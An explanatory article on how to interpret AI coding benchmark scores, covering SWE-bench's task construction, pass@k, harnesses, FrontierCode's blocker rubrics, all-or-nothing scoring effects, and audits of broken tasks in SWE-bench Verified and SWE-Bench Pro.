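# How to read success rates on coding benchmarks: real ability, flawed tasks, saturation and leaderboard gaps

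## What a coding benchmark measures and how its score is computed

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for grading the answers. Researchers give each task to an AI model, a program grades the answers, and the model's score is the share of tasks it completed. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and independent testers collect them in ranked tables called leaderboards. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, writes in BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that the experience of real users is the ultimate measure of a product, but companies that build AI into programming tools learn about it late, so they need benchmarks as a quicker substitute.

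How well a benchmark score reflects real coding ability depends on the steps that lead from a task to the final percentage. In many current benchmarks, these steps are based on SWE-bench's design, so one SWE-bench task is enough to illustrate them.

### From bug report to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, which is a written report. A developer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. The developer often includes tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its results. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the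 tests with and without each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it was before the fix. It does not receive the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests, or the developer's own fix, which serves as the reference solution or "gold patch". On average, an issue is 195 words long, a repository has 438,000 lines, and the reference solution changes about 33 of them, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

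One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, a Sphinx extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the user had switched on a certain setting. Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, and made it easier by giving it the file that needed the change. SWE-Llama produced a patch, a file that lists the lines to delete and add. The patch changed the right function, but its new code behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the reference solution checks the setting first.

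Software applies the patch to the old repository and runs two groups of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the reference solution, so they check whether the patch broke something that used to work. A patch has to pass every test in both groups. SWE-Llama's patch failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the correct text. The task therefore counted as unresolved, and the model got no credit for finding the right function. If the patch had passed every test, clumsy code would not have lowered the score.

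In other tasks the issue and the test match even more closely. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that `kernS` now returns that expression correctly. A correct fix is unlikely to fail that test. Audits of SWE-bench's successors have found that some tasks are less fair.

The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%, or about 45 tasks. Only 43% of its patches could be applied to the repository, and the rest failed before any tests ran. The score therefore partly reflects how well Claude 2 handled a file format, as well as how well it understood software.

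### Verifier, harness and reasoning effort

A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a solution. Anthropic calls it a "grader" and calls an attempt a "trial". SWE-bench's verifier uses only tests. Some newer benchmarks add a rubric, a list of written criteria, and have a language model judge whether the code meets them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests with a rubric and distinguishes two kinds of error that any verifier can make. A false negative occurs when the verifier rejects a correct solution, for example because a test requires one exact wording of an error message. A false positive occurs when it accepts a wrong solution, typically because the tests don't check some of the behavior.

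A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, to open files, run commands and read the results. The 2023 SWE-bench experiments used almost no harness. A search algorithm picked some files, and the model wrote its patch without being able to run anything. SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors and a tool for searching a directory (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Model developers now sell their own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

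A score therefore describes a model running in a particular harness at a particular reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation the model uses for thinking before and during its work. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 67 points on its coding index for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Those two figures alone don't show how much of the three-point difference comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. Effort can be even harder to determine, because Epoch AI points out that some harnesses adjust it themselves in ways that an outside tester can neither see nor correct.

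### One attempt or several

Models do not give the same answer every time, and a task that a model solves on Monday it may fail on Tuesday. Testers often make several attempts at each task for this reason, and then need a rule for turning the attempts into one number. The standard rule comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, make n attempts (n must be at least k), count the c that the verifier accepts, and compute

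pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. C(n−c, k) counts the choices that contain nothing but failures, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all failed. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the figure for the benchmark.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in two. For k = 1, there are five ways to pick an attempt and three of them are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of attempts that succeeded. For k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts, and only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

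Treating 0.4 as the model's true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues show. The 0.4 is itself an estimate and may be too high or too low. Because the chance of failure is cubed, errors in the two directions do not cancel, and the result is on average below the true value.

The choice of k can greatly change the score. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested (not the harness now sold under that name), solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough. To benefit from the extra attempts, a programmer at work would have to pick out a correct program without the hidden tests, so pass@1 is usually the more relevant figure.

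Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they solve each task. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 40%, and so does a model that succeeds in two of five attempts at every task. By the formula above, the first model's pass@3 is still 40%, but the second's is 90%. The first model is much better for unsupervised work, provided the user knows which tasks it can do.

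### From HumanEval to tasks written from scratch

Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in 2021. It has 164 short Python exercises, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, each with about eight tests. The researchers wrote every exercise by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which might have contained solutions to any exercises they copied.

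SWE-bench (2023) gave up that protection in order to use real bugs from real projects. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check whether 1,699 of the tasks were solvable, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these 500 tasks, compared with 16% of the original set.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) raised the difficulty with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. On average, the reference solutions change 107 lines in four files. The paper kept 1,134 of the tasks private so that models could not train on them. The best model it tested resolved 43.6% of the public tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents. Scores that high on SWE-bench Verified leave little room to tell strong models apart.

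Some 2026 benchmarks, like HumanEval, use newly written tasks as a precaution, but on a far larger scale. DeepSWE's tasks require new work on existing open-source projects and are not based on earlier pull requests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 34 tasks in which the model builds a program from scratch and 35 in which it works on existing code. Each task is a series of requests, and at every step the model must continue from the code it wrote before, including any mistakes.

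*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) identifies the coding benchmarks that the developers of three leading models used in their release reports. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the newest of their kind in October 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Reports that used it |
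|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | Long changes to open-source projects | All three |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Varied jobs on a command line | All three |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 150 | Changes fit for a maintainer to merge | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| FrontierSWE 2 | 34 | Implementation, optimization, scientific computing, AI research | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SWE-Atlas, question part | 124 (of 284) | Questions about a codebase | GPT-6 Astra |
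| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 (731 public) | Larger fixes and new features | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | GitHub issues in nine programming languages | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 (first release) | JavaScript issues with images or video | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Whole web applications from a description | Gemini 4 Argon |

The list includes neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench Verified. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, so a reader who relies on the companies' own publications can compare the three models on two of the nine benchmarks. FrontierSWE has so few tasks that each is worth almost three percentage points. A benchmark's tasks can also change between versions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks and repaired nineteen for version 4.0, so a score on an earlier version comes from a somewhat different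 test.

### What the score stands for

A pass rate describes how a model did on certain tasks, but most readers want to know how well the model programs. Measurement researchers call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct, and a benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score represents that ability. A spelling test has good construct validity as a measure of spelling but poor validity as a measure of literary talent, though the two are probably somewhat correlated.

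Berndt and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for construct validity, including whether the tasks cover all sides of the ability, whether the score agrees with other measures of it, and whether the score predicts what it should. The first step is to state which ability the benchmark should measure, but they found an explicit statement for only two of the nine benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For six others they had to infer the ability from the tasks, and FrontierSWE's announcement contained too little information to infer one. They argue that nobody can check whether the tasks represent an ability that hasn't been stated, but they do not conclude that any of the nine benchmarks is invalid.

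SWE-bench Verified covers a narrower range of tasks than its name suggests. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, that nearly half come from one project (the web framework Django), and that annotators estimated an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system, which none of the tasks involves.

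Benchmarks also differ in how much they tell the model. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench task to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The instructions list the cases the hidden verifier will check and the required speed, at least 5,000 times that of the original. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, wanted FrontierCode to test instead whether a model can work out from a brief request what the project's maintainers would expect. Both kinds of task are fair tests, and a programmer may well be good at one and mediocre at the other.

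Models' scores, and the gaps between them, can change considerably from one version of a benchmark to the next. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 led SWE-2 by 54.6% to 50.0%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, it led by 45.5% to 23.9%.

A typical leaderboard entry gives a leading model's score as 54.6%. This score is for the 100 hardest tasks of FrontierCode 1.1, with the model at its best-performing reasoning effort. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it is an average of rubric scores over five runs, not a pass rate. It is hard to judge from the percentage alone how well the model programs.

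## Find out what the percentage counts

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's own coding model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 73.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, 50.0% on the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1 and 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. Because all four scores are for the same model, nearly all of the 65-point gap between the highest and the lowest must come from differences between the benchmarks. The ranking of models also changes with the benchmark, since SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 92.8% to 89.9% but lost to it on Terminal-Bench 4 by 27.3% to 57.9%.

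A benchmark's builders decide which tasks it contains and what a solution must achieve to earn credit. Either decision can bring a strong model's score down to about half, and a reader who doesn't know about those decisions can easily mistake the low score for a limit of the model.

### How the choice of tasks sets the score

FrontierCode's 150 tasks come from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers who maintain those repositories wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu and colleagues report results for all 150 tasks (Extended), the 100 hardest (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond.

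Because the sets are nested, we can estimate Opus 4.8's score on each third of the tasks. It averaged (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) / 50 = 55.2% on the 50 tasks in Main but not in Diamond, and (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50 = 86.8% on the 50 easiest. Both figures are approximate because each published score is for the reasoning effort that gave the best result, which may differ between sets. The overall score of 51.8% is the average of these two scores and the 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Without those hardest tasks, the model would have scored about 71%.

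Benchmark makers have good reason to aim for mid-range scores, because a test on which every model scores 90%, or 5%, hardly separates them. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the spread of its scores, from 11.7% to 67.7% across 13 models, as a strength. A top score near 50% on a new benchmark often means that its makers chose the difficulty well.

The nested sets can also mislead readers who compare scores from different sources. According to Berndt and colleagues, the release reports for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 use the Extended set of FrontierCode 1.1, whereas Epoch AI charts the harder Main set. Each model can therefore have two correct scores on the same benchmark. Cognition announced on X that Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 53.8% on Extended. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on Main, which leaves out the 50 easiest tasks, so the similar percentages don't show that the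 models performed equally well.

### What earns credit on FrontierCode

Each FrontierCode task has its own rubric. On Hacker News, swyx, a member of the team, put the total at 3,000 criteria, or roughly 20 per task. Hidden tests check the program's behavior, and commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. Other criteria limit how many lines or files the model may change. A language model reads the code and judges its design and style. If the model has to write its own tests, the verifier runs them on the old, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code would not have caught the problem.

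The maintainer who writes a task marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something the maintainer would insist on before merging the change. Most people would expect correctness to be one, but speed and the size of the change can be blockers too. Readability is a typical non-blocker. Lu and colleagues compute two numbers from these criteria. The pass rate is the share of solutions that clear every blocker. The score of a single solution is

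score = 0 if the solution fails any blocker; otherwise (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria)

The published average is for the model's best reasoning effort, which may be slower and more expensive than the setting a customer uses. Since version 1.1, a solution can also score zero because the model looked up an answer on the internet.

The score depends mostly on how many solutions clear every blocker, even though the formula seems to give partial credit. Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on Extended with a pass rate of 57.6%. If both figures come from the same runs, the solutions that passed earned 53.8 / 57.6 = 93% of the available points on average. Solutions that failed a blocker would then account for 42.4 of the 46.2 points Sonnet 5 lost. A FrontierCode score of 54.6% therefore means that a little more than half of the solutions cleared every blocker and that most of those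 were nearly perfect by the maintainers' criteria, not that the model's code was about half right.

### Working code that scores zero

Lu and colleagues illustrate their blockers with a task from jsonschema, a C++ project. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that the program will use to print all its warnings. Whether or not the user has asked for detailed output, the function must add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

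The maintainer wants each multi-line warning to go through a single call of `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would accept both versions. But one of the blockers requires the single call, and Opus 4.8's solution got zero.

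Lu and colleagues consider this a real failure. Programmers write a function like `LOG_WARNING()` so that they can later change how warnings work by editing one place in the code. If a maintainer redirected warnings to a file, Opus 4.8's version would send only the first line of each long message there and print the rest on the screen. The instructions also require the function for every warning message, and the later lines are part of the message.

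A critic could reply that Opus 4.8's code has all three properties listed in the instructions, which don't mention multi-line messages. The flaw does no harm until someone changes the function, and a reviewer could have it fixed with one comment, yet the model loses as much credit for it as for code that doesn't compile. Another maintainer might have made the same criterion a non-blocker, and Lu and colleagues themselves call rubric design inherently subjective. Berndt and colleagues argue more generally that measuring code quality requires a theory of quality, and that people with different goals may judge the same code differently even when they share a theory.

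Lu and colleagues have the better case if the score measures what they intended it to, which is whether a maintainer would merge the change as submitted. The failure matters much less to someone who needs a small tool that prints the right warnings, and it is not evidence that Opus 4.8 cannot write a working logging function.

### Why all-or-nothing rules give low scores

Counting a task as solved only when every requirement is met can greatly lower the success rate, even if each requirement is easy for the model. Suppose a task has 35 requirements, and the model meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49, so it would score about 49% on a benchmark of such tasks.

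The table shows the share of tasks such a model completes for other levels of reliability and other numbers of requirements.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 10 requirements | 35 requirements | 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

With 35 requirements, a model that improves from 98% to 99% on each gains 21 points on the benchmark. A large jump on a leaderboard can therefore come from a small change in how often the model gets a detail wrong. That change may still matter a great deal to users, who also need the whole program to work.

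Real failures are rarely independent. A bad decision early in the work can break ten requirements at once, and a model that misreads the instructions may miss most of them. Clustered failures affect fewer tasks, so the model completes more than 49%. Depending on how its failures are distributed, a model that meets 98% of the requirements could complete anywhere from 30% to 98% of the tasks. The score would be 98% if every failed task missed all 35 of its requirements, and 30% if no two failures hit the same task, because 35 × 2% = 70% of the tasks would then fail.

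FrontierCode 2.0, which has replaced version 1.1 on the public leaderboard, gives a practical case. Its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than those of the original benchmark. If a model clears every blocker on half of its tasks, and someone adds 43% more blockers of the same difficulty, the independent model predicts that it will pass only 0.5^1.43 ≈ 37%. Cognition compared several models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 in October 2026, each at its best reasoning effort:

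| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, two open-weight models, scored about 44% on version 1.1 and less than 20% on version 2.0. Claude Fable 5.1, which is missing from this comparison, had scored 50.9% on version 1.1 in September.

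Every model lost points, as the calculation predicts, but the losses are too uneven for the number of blockers to explain them all. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost about ten points each, while the other four models in the table lost between 40% and 52% of their scores. The tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Many criteria now test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions leave out but a careful programmer would infer. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and the model should find and fix both. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are probably better at this than the other four, but version 1.1 hardly showed the difference.

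### Whole programs, with and without partial credit

E2E-SWE, a benchmark from Meta, has a stricter passing rule and much larger programs than FrontierCode, yet several models score well above half on it. The model gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has four hours to build a complete project without internet access. The 186 tasks cover 11 programming languages, and the real project behind a typical task has about 7,400 lines of code. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test, and the median task has 38. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 67.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.2%. These results, which Ding and colleagues published on October 1, 2026, do not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

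If every task had exactly 38 tests and failures were independent, a model with a pass rate of 67.7% would pass each test 99.0% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the 13 models, had a pass rate of 11.7%, so it would pass each test 94.5% of the time. On these assumptions, a difference of less than five points per test produces a 56-point gap between the two models' pass rates.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.9% of these whole projects but scored only 34.3% on FrontierCode's Main set, where it had to change existing code. Much of the difference is probably due to how detailed the instructions are. Ding and colleagues require the specification to state every behavior the tests check, unless it follows from a standard convention, and a typical specification is about 17,000 characters long. FrontierCode's requests are brief, so the model has to infer much of the required behavior.

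Ding and colleagues also ran their models on NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark with 104 tasks of the same kind, and all but the two strongest scored near 10%. Its hidden tests come from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check their own code, not someone else's version of it. Ding and colleagues suspect that many of the tasks can't be solved from the specification alone. On E2E-SWE, they found in their own audit that flaws in the tasks changed the result of about 2% of attempts.

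They also defend giving no partial credit. A program that lacks one critical function may be useless even if it passes most of its tests. The share of tests passed also depends on how the tests are divided up. One author may check a function with a single test and another with twelve, so the same program would get different scores. Both arguments are sound, but a benchmark without partial credit gives the same score to a model that always fails by one test and a model that produces nothing.

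ProgramBench reports both how many tasks a model resolves and what fraction of the tests it passes. The model gets a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the database SQLite. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that none of the first models tested, in the spring of 2026, resolved a single task. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

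These results are old, but they show how a second number helps. If Opus 4.7 had passed at least 95% of the tests on most programs, the zero would have come mainly from the strict rule. It almost never got that close, so the models were far from reproducing these programs. Part of the difficulty is working out what the original program does. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* points out that the documentation describes only some of the behavior the tests check, and that leading models used 23% to 34% of their actions to try out the original.

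If a benchmark gives partial credit and five tests check the same behavior, that behavior counts five times, and a model can collect many points for easy parts of the program. Vetto therefore built a new set of 50 tasks in the same format. Five models write tests for each program in up to 15 runs, and Vetto removes the redundant tests. Vetto reports the tasks a model fully resolved, the tasks it almost resolved, and an average that includes partial progress.

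Vibe Code Bench, in which the model builds a web application from a description, has a far more lenient rule. A second AI system operates the application in a browser and works through sequences of actions called workflows. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. Each application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average across applications. The 100 applications have 964 workflows and 10,131 steps, or about ten workflows per application and ten steps per workflow.

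The model from the earlier calculation, which gets each detail right 98% of the time, would also score about 98% here. A workflow of ten steps passes if at most one of them fails, and the probability of that is 0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.98. If all 100 steps of an application had to succeed, the model would score 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% on the same applications.

A benchmark can also set its pass mark above what human experts achieved. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley took the code of 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution, and had AI models write a replacement. A model passes only if its code does better than the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. The same model scored a similar 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, but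 failing there means writing a change that a maintainer would send back, whereas a model can fail a FrontierCS 2 task with code as good as that of the specialists who published the method.

### Broad names and few numbers

The names developers give to the abilities they measure are usually much broader than these rules. Berndt and colleagues could compare names and metrics for eight of the nine benchmarks in the three release reports. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, and five of those report nothing else. FrontierCode adds its weighted score, and SWE-Atlas adds a pass rate for its rubrics alone. Vibe Code Bench reports only the share of workflows that pass. The abilities these benchmarks are meant to measure, as stated by the developers or inferred from the tasks by Berndt and colleagues, include "software engineering capability" for DeepSWE and "coding capability" for FrontierCode.

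Turning instructions into code that passes tests shows that a model can implement things. Berndt and colleagues argue that it doesn't show whether the model can clarify requirements, design a system's architecture, review other people's code or maintain a system over time.

None of this shows that a benchmark is invalid. Berndt and colleagues did not systematically audit how developers checked their benchmarks, so evidence of validity they did not look for may well exist. A narrow benchmark can be a good measure of a narrow ability. Berndt and colleagues inferred "command-line use" as the ability Terminal-Bench tests, and a pass rate on 66 command-line tasks is much closer to a measure of that than of software engineering in general.

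Information about difficulty would make many scores easier to interpret, as FrontierCode's three sets did for Opus 4.8. Berndt and colleagues examined seven benchmarks and found that only two give the difficulty of individual tasks. Terminal-Bench lists an estimate of how long an expert would need, and SWE-Bench Pro marks its hard tasks. On the other five, a model could score 50% by solving all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or by solving half of each, and readers can't tell which from the published task data.

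## Check how many failures are the benchmark's fault

A model that scores 50% has failed half of its attempts, but some failures come from broken tasks rather than bad code. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, lists four kinds of flaw: overly strict tests, low-coverage tests, underspecified prompts (the instructions given to the model) and misleading prompts. Low-coverage tests raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions, while the other three flaws lower scores by making the verifier reject correct ones. A benchmark can have many flaws of both sorts, and its published percentages don't show which sort prevails.

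### Four ways to break a task

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, as an example of overly strict tests. Pylint comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to include type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added the feature put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention the name. A model that builds the feature correctly but calls its function something else fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

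Its example of an underspecified prompt comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. One user reported that it misses the root 0 when p divides a. The developer's pull request fixed that bug and two other reported problems with the function. The tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only the missing root. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing root correctly and then fail the tests for the other two problems.

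An unstated requirement can be fair, and FrontierCode 2.0 includes some on purpose. OpenAI counts a prompt as underspecified only if the model could not reasonably infer what is missing, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as reasonable.

The low-coverage cases come from SWE-Bench Pro. One of its tasks asks for a new cache in flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests cover only error handling. A read function that always returns "false" passes them, and so does a write function that does nothing. In another task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, points out that both of the task's tests still supply an email address.

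A prompt is misleading if it points the model toward the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests. Dan and colleagues found a task whose prompt specifies that a function receives one type of object, while the test passes it another. The LessWrong post describes a worse case, again from flipt, involving an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The original developer wrote the operator incorrectly, and the tests reproduce the mistake. For example, 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test requires "false", so a model has to write the same bug to pass.

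### Which tasks OpenAI looked at

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them flawed. That share can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the tasks weren't chosen at random. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. Overly strict tests accounted for 35.5% of the 138, underspecified prompts for 18.8% and other problems for 5.1%.

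Models fail tasks that reject correct solutions, so these tasks make up a much larger share of a sample of failed tasks than of the whole benchmark. If the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are all sound, the flawed share of SWE-bench Verified is 82 / 500 = 16.4%. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the audit left out tasks that o3 solved every time, and o3 may have solved some of those thanks to low-coverage tests.

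The 59.4% figure helps explain why progress on the benchmark had nearly stopped. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500 tasks, and the 82 flawed tasks could account for most of those failures.

As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of their failures. Suppose a benchmark rejects every correct solution on 10% of its tasks. Those tasks account for a fifth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, half at 80%, and five-sixths at 88%. This makes the flaws easier to find once models are strong. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 faulty tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, and think the faults would have been hard to spot before the best agents approached the maximum score.

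In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it published an audit of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An automated filter checked every task's prompt, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

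These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, but the closer review left out the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. A filter that relies partly on failed attempts will tend to miss a task that every model passes because its tests check too little. Even among the flagged tasks, the two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

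People outside OpenAI had already found similar problems. The LessWrong post, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks using Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, a much larger number than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean 66% of the tasks gave wrong results. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, for example to stop them from running the whole project's tests when a few would do. Another 141 had tests that required something the prompt didn't state, but most of those repairs were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list, that reviewers made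 in a final pass over the whole set. Contracted engineers also rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks that Scale AI's own audits had flagged. The share of tasks counted as "broken" depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count, so it helps to check each audit's rule before comparing their results.

### The ceiling check

Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its result but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can drop the broken tasks and recompute the scores, but the totals still allow a useful check.

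If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. The highest score OpenAI cites for these tasks is 80.3%, or about 587 passes. Even if the model solved every sound task, 587 − 482 = 105 of its passes came from broken ones. With the agent review's count of 200 broken tasks, 531 are sound, and at least 56 passes came from broken ones.

A model can therefore pass many "broken" tasks, so 66% or 70% is not the highest score it can reach on this benchmark. Low-coverage tests are the simplest explanation, since a model can pass them with half a solution. But the engineers named low coverage as the main problem for only about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of the 105 passes came from tasks with a different main problem. Using the agent review's figures, the minimum is 26.

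A model can pass some of those tasks without having seen the answer. It may guess the name a strict test requires, especially if similar functions nearby follow a pattern. It may fix a related bug the prompt omits, or follow the surrounding code where the prompt is misleading. Some of these tasks also have weak tests, since the engineers often gave a task more than one label. A model that has memorized the original fix also passes, and OpenAI showed in February that leading models could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's reference solutions. The ceiling check doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

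The model that scored 80.3% could have passed anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%, and if it passed only 105 broken tasks, it passed every sound one. For a model that scores below 66%, the check can't show that any pass fell on a broken task, because all of its passes could be on sound tasks. A model that scores 43.6%, for example, has 319 passes, which is fewer than the 482 sound tasks.

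### Correcting a score for misgrading

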